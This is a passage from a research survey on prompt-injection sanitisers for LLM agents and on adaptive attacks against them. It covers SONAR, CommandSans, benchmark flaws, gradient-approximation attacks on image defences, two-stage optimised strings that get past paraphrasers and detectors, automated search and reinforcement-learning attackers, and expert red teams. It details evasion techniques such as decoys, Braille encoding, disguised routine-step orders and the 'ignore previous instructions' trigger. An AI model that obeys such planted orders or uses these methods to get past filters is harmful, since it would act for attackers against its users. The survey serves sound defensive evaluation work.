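The attacker could escape the dilemma with an order that works on the agent but not on the sanitiser's model, much like the conditional orders that got past MELON. Geng and colleagues wrote two such orders by hand, which succeeded in 3% and 0% of cases. But even with no defence, the same orders worked only about 40% of the time, compared with 96% for the strongest fixed attack on the same documents. They also used a search program to reduce the attention that the injected words received, and the resulting attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The tests therefore rule out some obvious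 ways round PISanitizer, but they did not include human attackers or a language model that kept revising its texts.

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, look for sentences that conflict with the user's request. Their sanitiser, SONAR, uses a model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence Sᵢ and the user's request I, it calculates two numbers:

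aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

An ordinary sentence about lunch neither follows from Anna's request for a summary nor contradicts it, so both numbers are close to zero. An order to drop the summary and do something else should have a low a and a high c. SONAR expresses each number in standard deviations from the average for that document, and adds the two into a suspicion score:

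qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

SONAR starts its deletions with sentences that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's mean. It then removes neighbouring sentences that also fit badly with the request, and others closely connected in meaning to one of the starting sentences. Datta and colleagues report that this brought the attack success rate close to zero across several models and datasets, well below the rates for nine other defences.

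The inference model only produces scores, so, like the CommandSans classifier, it cannot carry out an order in the text. The scores can still miss an attack. Datta and colleagues give the example of an injected request to answer in German, which does not contradict a user's request for a translation. They added a separate check for sentences that read like commands, but an order phrased as a statement of fact might pass both. SONAR also deletes the most suspicious sentence when none stands out, so even a clean document can lose one. The researchers found that this had a negligible effect on performance, but it would matter more in a two-sentence email where one sentence gives the new time of a meeting.

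### A sanitiser made from one prompt

CommandSans, DataFilter and SONAR all took considerable design work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler rewriting sanitiser in a paper on whether "firewalls" are all that agents need or whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. The sanitiser is a short prompt telling an ordinary language model to remove any injection unrelated to the user's task and return the rest in the same format. They did not train the model or adjust the prompt for each benchmark.

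| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, sanitiser | Utility, no defence | Utility, sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |
| InjecAgent, plain orders | 8.30% | 0.30% | not measured | not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |

These results are for GPT-4o, and utility was measured on tasks with no attack present. τ-bench is a set of conversational tasks, to which the researchers added attempts to steal data. They also tried a second firewall, which removes unneeded private information from what the agent sends to a tool. Used alone, this firewall left the ASR on AgentDojo at 18.15%. Combining the two firewalls kept the ASR at zero but cut utility to 58.41%, so the sanitiser did better alone.

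The paper's abstract describes these results as perfect security on all four benchmarks, but 16.33% of attacks still succeeded on Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute these successes to the benchmark's scoring, which counts a call to any of the attacker's tools as a success, even when the tool does something harmless.

They conclude that if one untuned prompt can score this well, the benchmarks can no longer separate good defences from mediocre ones. The sanitiser's model probably hadn't seen the attacks in training, because the benchmarks came out after the main models' training data ended. The scores are more likely high because the attacks are easy to recognise, since many come in conspicuous tags or fixed formats. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, the sanitiser's model was almost exactly as confident in its output when the text contained an injection as when the text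 was clean.

Besides the AgentDojo faults that lowered measured utility, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a fault in Agent Security Bench that inflated the ASR. In this benchmark, the agent plans its work in steps and chooses tools for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to those the agent chose, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls it. Most of the apparent successes came from this addition. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tool, the ASR for an undefended GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

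The utility score in Agent Security Bench is unreliable too. The benchmark's tools return the same text whatever input the agent gives them, and the score depends only on whether the agent called the expected tools. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% by calling every available tool at every step. InjecAgent does not measure utility, so a filter that deleted all its input would get a perfect result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers replace both benchmarks with a corrected version of AgentDojo for security tests.

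### The three-stage attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a sequence of three attacks to find out what the standard attacks had missed, using each later attack only where the previous one had failed. They ran the sequence in AgentDojo's Slack setting against their own sanitiser and against PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model identifies the injected text and software deletes it.

The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack. The second used seven new templates that disguised the attacker's order as something trustworthy, such as a casual note from the user or an entry in a system's task list. Some included a decoy, an obvious fake attack for the sanitiser to delete while the real order sat nearby. In the third stage, a language model revised the attack over ten rounds, using a description of the defence, examples of earlier successes and failures, and the defence's response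 to its last attempt.

| Stage | Additional cases broken, PromptArmor | Additional cases broken, sanitiser |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven disguised templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Ten rounds of revision | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

The union attack success rate (ASR) against the sanitiser rose from 0% to 30%, although the agent and its tasks stayed the same. More than a third of the increase came from the seven templates, which nobody revised during the test, so a better fixed list would have exposed part of the weakness.

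Bhagwatkar and colleagues stress that their sanitiser held up much better than PromptArmor and that breaking it took a more capable attacker. This is a fair reading of the comparison, but the 30% attack success rate is only a lower bound on how often attacks could succeed, because it comes from one AgentDojo setting and ten rounds of revision.

In one successful third-stage attack printed in the paper, the sanitiser deleted the decoy but left the rest, reporting that it appeared to be legitimate data from an authenticated user. The agent read the remaining text and sent the attacker's link to a colleague.

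In another example, the researchers encoded AgentDojo's stock attack in Braille characters. The sanitiser's output included an explanation that it had removed the Braille as a possible attempt at concealment, but it had actually translated most of the message into plain English. The agent followed the order and booked the attacker's hotel. The researchers had tried other encodings, but the sanitiser removed most of them or the model's interface rejected the characters. A sanitiser that can only delete text could have missed the Braille but could not have translated it for the agent.

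### What fixed lists are good for

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run again, so it suits regression testing, which means repeating old tests after every change to a program. Human attackers cannot repeat their work exactly, because they remember what they tried. Running a list overnight can reveal that a change has broken something that used to work, as BIPIA did with the hardened version of CommandSans. Small differences in results still need repeated runs to confirm them. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o gave varying results even on the setting that should make it most predictable.

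Fixed lists also let researchers compare defences under the same conditions, provided that one team runs them all. Figures from different papers are much harder to compare. Three teams ran AgentDojo's stock attack on an undefended GPT-4o and got three quite different results:

| Study | ASR, no defence | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 34.67% | 629 |
| Wang and colleagues | 42.2% | 949 |
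| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 57.69% | 949 |

The teams used different versions of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues used an earlier release of GPT-4o than Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Even without a defence, the highest and lowest figures differ by 23 percentage points. A defence with an ASR of 3% in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than a defence with an ASR of 5% in another.

A fixed set of tasks works well for measuring utility, because no attacker is needed. The tasks can also show why utility fell. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine ordinary AgentDojo tasks that went wrong in at least two of three runs with the sanitiser on. In two of them the sanitiser had deleted something the agent needed, and in the other seven the agent had the information but made a mistake. The same runs also measure delay. GPT-4o took 511 seconds to complete the ordinary tasks without the sanitiser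 and 1,697 seconds with it. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds only about half a second to a three-second task.

A bad score on a fixed list is strong evidence against a defence, if the scoring is sound. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that putting marks around tool outputs left the attack success rate on AgentDojo at 41.65%. That is enough to reject the defence without testing an adaptive attack, because an attacker can use the attacks already on the list.

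### Why good scores mislead

A benchmark can have hundreds of cases but very few distinct attacks. A typical AgentDojo run has 949 cases but puts every malicious instruction in the same wrapper. If a filter stopped all 949 and the cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true attack success rate was below about 0.3%. That figure would apply to new tasks and goals in the same wrapper, but not to other wrappers.

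When estimating how a filter handles untested wrappers, the sample size is the number of wrappers tested. Wang and colleagues used four on AgentDojo. If a filter stopped four wrappers drawn at random from everything attackers use, up to 53% of all wrappers could still get through by the same calculation, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. In practice, the tests give weaker evidence than a random sample would, because researchers reuse well-known wrappers, which filter designers also know.

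Many of these wrappers share a few trigger phrases. InjecAgent has a plain version of each attack and an "enhanced" version, which adds a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Wang and colleagues tested Meta's PromptGuard detector on both, with GPT-4o as the agent. It cut the ASR from 38.6% to 0.1% for the enhanced attacks, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% for the plain ones. The detector had learned to recognise the added sentence and missed nearly every attack without it, so it would have looked almost perfect if tested only on the enhanced attacks.

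Trigger phrases also become less effective as models change. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a later release of GPT-4o, the enhanced attacks succeeded in 3.8% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the plain ones. They suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore such blatant wording. A list of old attacks can therefore make a new model look safer than it is, with or without a sanitiser.

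A sanitiser's training data may also resemble the test. Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter on three types of attack: plain orders, orders to ignore earlier instructions, and fake answers that make the user's task look finished. Four of the six attacks in their SEP test belong to these types or combine them, and a fifth extends the fake answer into a longer fake conversation. The researchers used different wordings for training and testing, so the filter could not succeed by memorising phrases, but most of the strategies were already familiar from training.

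CommandSans was tested on some of the same benchmarks that shaped its development. The labelling prompt for GPT-4 contained two worked examples, one of which was AgentDojo's stock attack with the instruction correctly tagged. During development, Das and colleagues compared versions of the classifier on tool outputs from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. For the hardened version, they added 460 training texts that resembled Agent Security Bench, which raised the classifier's F1 score on that benchmark's outputs from 0.81 to 0.96. F1 accounts for both missed tokens and false alarms. The paper discloses these choices, which are normal in machine learning, but they make the AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench results weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The BIPIA results are more informative because BIPIA does not appear among the development data.

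Scoring rules can also hide successful attacks. Some tests count an attack only if the model's output begins with the attacker's chosen answer. Datta and colleagues looked for that answer anywhere in the output of SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. They found attack success rates of 37.98% for plain orders and 21.63% for orders to ignore earlier instructions, and noted that models often started on the user's task and carried out the attacker's later. For the main attack in their tests of PISanitizer, Geng and colleagues counted only outputs that began with the attacker's answer, so their near-zero success rates may exclude some attacks that succeeded later in the output.

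A defence that scores well on one kind of document can do badly on another, even against familiar attacks. Geng and colleagues tested DataFilter on their six sets of long documents, using a fixed attack that combined several standard wrappers. The ASR was between 18% and 30% on five of the sets. On a task of matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, the model's accuracy with no attack fell from 100% to 33% because DataFilter removed text the model needed.

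## Researchers re-testing published defences

A defence's designers usually write the attacks that test it, and they have little reason to continue once those attacks fail. Other researchers have therefore taken published defences, studied how each one works and built attacks specifically for it. This work began with image classifiers, and several of the defences that failed were image sanitisers.

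### Defences that cleaned up images

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An attacker can often make it give the wrong name by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To find these changes, the attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's error. The attacker then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error and repeats the process, sometimes thousands of times.

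Some defences tried to erase these changes before the picture reached the classifier. One team tested five methods: cropping and rescaling the picture, reducing the number of colour levels, compressing it as a JPEG, deleting random pixels and smoothing over the gaps, and patching it with pieces of clean photographs. The classifier labelled over 60% of pictures correctly with the best of these methods under the strongest attack the team tried.

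In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that such defences had mostly disrupted the attacker's calculation and left the classifier as easy to fool as before. Suppose a sanitiser rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest ten. If the attacker raises a pixel from 52 to 53, the sanitiser still rounds it to 50 and the classifier's output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker's search program has no direction to follow, even though a larger change would affect the output.

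Their solution was to ignore the sanitiser when calculating the gradient, but to keep it in place for everything else:

1. Run the picture through the sanitiser, which turns 52 into 50.
2. Calculate the gradient of the classifier alone, using the cleaned picture. It may show that a brighter pixel would increase the error.
3. Apply that change to the original picture, as if the sanitiser let every change through, so that 52 becomes 53.
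4. Repeat. When the pixel reaches 56, the sanitiser rounds it up to 60 and the change finally reaches the classifier.

If g is the sanitiser and f is the classifier, the attacker uses this approximation:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

It works because a sanitiser has to leave ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so g(x) is close to x, and a change in x produces a similar change in g(x) on average. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

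Some of the five sanitisers also made random choices, such as where to crop. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many of these choices to find a change that worked for most of them. The two methods together cut accuracy under attack from over 60% to 0% and let them choose which wrong name the classifier gave.

Another defence resized each picture at random and added a random border. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Seven of the nine defences they studied from one 2018 conference depended on disrupting the gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

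### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new image defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive tests. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

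One of the thirteen, a sanitiser called ME-Net, deleted random pixels and reconstructed the picture from the rest. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used the gradient approximation from 2018, which left the classifier 35% accurate. But they had calculated each gradient from a single random set of deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. The designers knew the defence was random and had repeated the whole attack from different starting points, but this did not help because each attempt still followed an unreliable gradient.

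Another defence blended each picture with others before classifying it. Its designers reported an accuracy of about 63% against attackers who did not know about the blending and 57% against attackers who did. The small gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because knowing how a defence works should normally help an attacker much more. Their attack cut accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the classifier's 42.5% without blending.

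Other tests failed because the search was maximising the wrong score. An automated attack needs a score to measure its progress, and some designers chose scores that could be high when the attack had failed, so even a perfect search would not have broken those defences.

Tramèr and colleagues generally used simpler attacks than the defences' designers had tried. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to fit each one to its defence by hand. Later work on language models has challenged this conclusion, since a language model can now do some of the fitting.

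### Paraphrasers and gibberish filters

In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied these questions in language models, using a search program that attached a 20-token string of gibberish to each harmful request. Paraphrasing the whole request with ChatGPT removed most of the string's effect on two of the three models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | With the attack string | With the string, after paraphrasing | Plain request, no string |
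|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought the attack success rates for Vicuna and Guanaco back to about the level for plain requests. Alpaca's rate was high throughout because it complied with nearly everything. The paraphraser therefore destroyed the gibberish but did little about the request itself.

Re-splitting the tokens was less effective. It lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no attack string, perhaps because Vicuna's safety training had used normally split text.

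The researchers also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. The attack strings were gibberish, so the filter caught all of them. When the search tried to make the strings probable as well as effective, they soon stopped working. Search programs had met such combined goals far more easily with images, because an attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but has to replace a whole token, and no gradient reliably shows which replacement will help. The stricter version of the filter, which checked text in short stretches, also blocked about one in ten ordinary requests.

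Jain and colleagues described how an adaptive attacker could get past the paraphraser in two stages. The attacker finds a string that works on the main model, then finds a second text that makes the paraphraser output that string. They tried the second stage on a paraphraser whose weights they had, and the paraphraser produced all ten tokens of the chosen string. They expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser's weights and prompt were secret. They also conceded that their favourable results depended on the weakness of existing search programs for text, which they said "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

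### Eight defences for agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the two-stage method on agents. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, with full access to the weights of the agent and the defence. The defences included paraphrasing, marks around the tool output, three detectors, and a model trained on examples of resisted attacks. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. More than half the attacks succeeded against each defence.

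The table gives the paraphrasing results, as ASR over test cases.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order, no defence | 56% | 9% |
| Ordinary optimised string, with paraphrasing | 53% | 8% |
| Two-stage string, with paraphrasing | 79% | 54% |

Zhan and colleagues tested a paraphraser as a defence for an agent running on Llama 3. It seemed to work very well against an ordinary attack string. They also tested a two-stage attack, which put one optimised string before the attacker's order and another after it. The second string made the paraphraser reproduce the first string and the order, which together made the agent call the attacker's tool. With the same paraphraser and the same cases, this attack succeeded almost seven times as often as the ordinary string.

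The detectors also failed against optimised attacks. One trained to recognise injections caught 61% of the unoptimised injections, but only 1% of the optimised attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama 3. For each detector, the search looked for strings that would both make the agent follow the injected instruction and make the detector classify the text as harmless.

These attackers had two great advantages because the paraphraser was the same small model as the agent. It was weaker than ChatGPT, and they could read its weights. A commercial sanitiser would normally give an outsider neither. The success rates also do not measure how much protection each defence gave, because an optimised string is a stronger attack than the plain order in the first row. A defence could stop many optimised strings and still have a higher ASR than an undefended agent facing plain orders.

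In other respects the tests may have been too easy on the defences. The researchers optimised their strings only for the agent's next action, so when the attacker wanted the agent to find private data and then send it somewhere, the strings did little to help with the second step. The researchers also did not measure utility. They did not test combinations of defences, which might have been harder to beat.

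### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues took up the problem in October 2025 with attacks that mostly needed no weights. Their twelve defences included Data Sentinel and MELON, the two that rely on a secret. They describe all their attacks, including those by people, as repetitions of four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: run them on the defended system and judge how close each came to the attacker's goal.
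3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use what happened to change how the next candidates are written.

In their search attack, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the candidates. It receives the attacker's goal and a sample of earlier attempts, with their scores and the system's responses. If a candidate tells Anna's assistant to forward her mail and the assistant only mentions the odd request in its summary, the next candidates might present forwarding as a step the assistant must complete before it can summarise.

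A second language model reads the response to each attempt and rates the attempt from 1 to 10, because most early candidates fail and knowing only whether an attack worked would give the search little guidance. When the defence was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence score. The program groups candidates by length and by how much they differ from others, then keeps the best in each group so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. It could try up to 800 candidates for each test case.

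The researchers' second automated attack used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Unlike the search, where the writing model learns only from the examples in its prompt, reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights. In each session, the attacking model had five attempts at a case and was shown the response and score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and adjusted the weights to make the better-scoring attacks more likely. They used a model without safety training, since it would be less inclined to refuse the work.

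The loop automates some of the fitting that Tramèr and colleagues thought people had to do, but the researchers still chose an attack for each defence and designed the scores.

### Results by type of defence

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the twelve defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Models trained on examples of attacks did no better than the other defences. StruQ, a model trained to keep instructions separate from data, failed in every test case, and so did Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections in agents, failed in 96% of cases. Many of the successful attacks on these models imitated the developer's instructions.

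The researchers tested the remaining injection defences, except Data Sentinel, on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace settings. The table compares AgentDojo's stock message with the search on two of the models. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Stock attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, GPT-5 Mini |
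|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 76% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 54% |

Spotlighting is the only defence in the table that transforms untrusted text and still passes all of it to the agent. With Gemini it stopped almost no attacks, and the search needed a median of 14 attempts to succeed, compared with 13 without a defence. But the version Nasr and colleagues describe marks off text with delimiters, which matches the lightest form of spotlighting, a form its designers advised against. The result is therefore weak evidence about the stronger forms.

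None of the twelve defences was a sanitiser that deletes or rewrites suspect passages, as CommandSans and DataFilter do. The closest evidence comes from tests by the designers of such sanitisers. In one of these tests, the same search reached an attack success rate of 83% against DataFilter.

PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks so much legitimate text will also block some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would remain if someone adjusted the detectors to raise fewer false alarms.

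Results for GPT-5 Mini were more mixed. The stock message never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a fixed test would have shown no difference between the defences. The search succeeded clearly less often against Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor than against the undefended model, while PromptGuard made no difference. Spotlighting lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points with no loss of utility. Nasr and colleagues write that defences of this kind add no robustness, which fits their Gemini results but not this one. They believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, but they did not test this.

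The successful texts often presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, such as a required check or a log entry. Putting more emphasis on the user's request does not help when the planted instruction appears to serve that request. The disguise also makes detection harder, since legitimate documents contain many such procedures. The search also included encodings, foreign languages and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

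### What the attacker gains by revising

An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts might succeed through repetition alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separated this effect from learning. (This is a different Jain from the one who tested paraphrasing.) The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a model reviewing an expense claim that includes a justification written by the attacker. In each "battle", an attacking model has up to 15 rounds. It is given its earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the defending model starts afresh every time.

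The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders and ran 945 battles. After one round, the attackers had won 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had won 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively.

To find out how much of this came from learning, the researchers ran further battles on three scenarios and hid earlier attempts and responses from some of the attackers. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 battles, while the others won none in 540 attempts. Both groups had a limit of 15 attempts per battle. Learning from failures evidently mattered much more than repetition, at least in these scenarios.

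Memory also helped the defending model. Attackers won 31.5% of battles when it had access to the earlier rounds, compared with 57.4% when it started afresh. An email assistant that begins a new session for each summary is in the weaker position, because it has no record of suspicious messages the same stranger has already sent.

Jain, Hartmann and Li also saved the attack texts from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged, three times against each model. The texts worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Texts developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas texts developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A company that tests its system with attacks collected elsewhere could therefore get a low attack success rate only because those attacks suited a different target.

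The choice of attacker also affected which weaknesses were found. Against each defender, the three attacking models together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone, using three times as many battles. Results also differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Opus gave away another user's password in 9 of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so in one each. Gemini accepted a paper because of a forged reviewer's score in 8 of 15, and the other two never did.

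The benchmark tests models rather than sanitisers, but it includes one simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, this paragraph lowered the share of battles attackers won from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios involving false claims of authority but had no effect on the password leak, so testing only one of those scenarios would have overstated or understated its overall effect.

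### Looking for different kinds of attack

A search optimised for a high success rate is rewarded for reusing whatever worked before, which makes it a poor way to find out how many different weaknesses a system has. In *AUTOPI*, published in November, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) built an attacker that looks for different kinds of attack. They used an existing classification of injections by how the text is constructed. Its six classes, which include imitating a trusted source, making the text hard to read, and applying social pressure, are divided into 34 techniques and 132 narrower types.

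AutoPI begins with a standard attack, then has a language model write one attack of each of the 132 types, tailored to the case. If an attack fails, AutoPI uses a separate prompt to have a model diagnose the failure, and the attack-writing model produces up to three new versions of the same type. AutoPI therefore makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per case. It can also skip the 132 types and use its whole budget to refine the standard attack.

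Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, using agents running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. They limited each attacker to the amount of computing the full sweep used. The last column comes from longer runs in which some attackers made more attempts.

| Attacker | Attempts per case | ASR over test cases | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
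| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

The sweep broke only half as many cases as Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but it found more kinds of weakness. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful texts claimed authority. A sanitiser that learned to remove such claims might do very well against Climbing the Hill but still let through an order written in French or framed as fiction, both of which worked for AutoPI.

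This matters most when developers use successful attacks as training data. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on extra machine-written attacks that mostly followed two templates. The attack success rate for an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of a technique available to it.

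AutoPI uses the same classification to write its attacks and to count them, which could favour it. The researchers reduced this problem by labelling every attacker's texts from the wording alone. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. On that comparison, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than 6 of 97 cases, and the standard attack alone broke 4, so it is hard to tell from those results which attacker is better.

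The main experiments tested both models without a separate defence. A natural next step would be to run the sweep against a sanitiser to see which kinds of instruction it misses and how often it fails.

### Scores, budgets and comparisons

An automated attacker optimises a score, which may not match the real goal of the attack. Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacking model for making the target likely to output a certain word. It learned to repeat the word many times in its own text, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This raised the score without testing whether StruQ could separate instructions from data. The researchers checked all their reported successes by hand to remove such cases, which becomes harder as the number of attacks grows.

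The same attacks can also produce different success counts under different scoring rules. Jain, Hartmann and Li counted 108 successes in their 945 battles under their main rule and 152 under a broader one that searched the whole output for forbidden text. For Opus, the count rose from 25 to 48. Some of the extra cases were real leaks that the main rule missed because they appeared in a refusal, but in others the model only repeated a marker that the attacker had supplied. The main rule also counted some false successes. In one scenario, the attacker wins if the model approves insecure code, but the rule counted some approvals of code that the attacker had already repaired. The abstract on the conference's website gives slightly higher success rates, 8.3 to 19.0%, which the full paper has since revised.

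Researchers disagree about how much computing an attacker should have. Athalye and colleagues argue that limits on it are artificial, since a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Jain and colleagues replied in 2023 that text attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computing as image attacks, so a defence that multiplies this requirement could be worth having. They gave their own attacker about 513,000 model evaluations. Nasr and colleagues accept that requiring more computing can provide security, as it does in cryptography, but not when a day on a cluster of rented processors is enough to break the defence.

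Whether an attack on a sanitiser is worthwhile depends partly on what the attacker stands to gain and how often he can reuse a successful text. An attack that takes 800 attempts may not be worthwhile for one person's holiday plans, but it could be for a company's bank account. It also depends on whether he can make the attempts in private, since 800 strange emails to Anna would attract attention.

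An ASR from a search should be reported with the search's budget. In the ICML benchmark, success was still rising when the attackers reached their limit of 15 rounds, so the 7.9 to 16.8% would probably have been higher with more rounds. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but its results varied widely between runs, and they made only one run per case. Several fresh starts might have broken cases that a single long run did not. The number of attempts can also be a misleading measure of budget, because one attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, once training is included.

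Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the defences. Where possible, they tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, and they picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. A jailbreak defence that failed in 100% of cases is not necessarily worse than an injection defence that failed in 95%, because the attackers had different goals. Comparisons within the AgentDojo table are safer, since the cases and the search were the same, but with 80 cases and one run each, a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

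These studies also do not estimate what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because instructions planted in that text could not change the plan in most of the cases they had selected. They add that such agents can do only a limited range of tasks. For example, an agent cannot work this way if it has to read an email before deciding what to do next.

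## Expert red teams hired to break one sanitiser

An automated search can try hundreds of attacks, but researchers must choose the score it optimises and often the strategies it starts from. Two teams also asked human experts to attack a sanitiser by hand. Das and colleagues tested CommandSans in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested their image-rendering defence in September 2026. Both defences had done well against fixed lists of attacks, but the experts got past both.

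### The CommandSans challenge

The target was a simple email agent that could read, search and send messages. An expert could place one email in its inbox, and the user then always asked for a summary of emails about the bank UBS. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the UBS summary to one outside address, or a particular harmful message to another.

The experts had the source code, the agent's prompts and the contents of the inbox. Das and colleagues withheld only the weights of the classifier that tags words for deletion. The experts could switch the sanitiser off to check whether an email worked on the bare agent, then switch it on and adapt the email. After each attempt they saw a score, a record of the agent's actions and the exact words the sanitiser had deleted.

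This is far more feedback than a stranger would get from Anna's assistant. The experts did not have the classifier's weights, so they could not run a private search against it. A patient attacker might get round this by training a similar classifier and practising on that. The original classifier started as a public model and was trained on public texts, and the paper includes the prompt that GPT-4 was given to label them.

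Das and colleagues do not say how many experts took part, how long they worked, whether they were paid or which model ran the agent. Readers therefore cannot tell how much effort a successful attack took, or whether the experts stopped because they ran out of ideas or out of time.

### One success in 36 submissions

With the sanitiser off, 34.37% of the submitted emails achieved one of the two goals, compared with 2.82% with it on. Utility was above 98% in both conditions, so the sanitiser did not stop the agent doing its job.

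The experts' ASR of 2.82% is lower than the 5.80% that AgentDojo's stock message achieved against CommandSans, probably because the two rates count attempts differently. Experts with the source code are unlikely to be less dangerous than one ready-made message. AgentDojo counts one finished attack per case, while the challenge counts every submission, including first drafts and emails sent only to see what the sanitiser would delete. An expert who fails 35 times and then finds a reliable trick has a working attack even though their ASR is below 3%.

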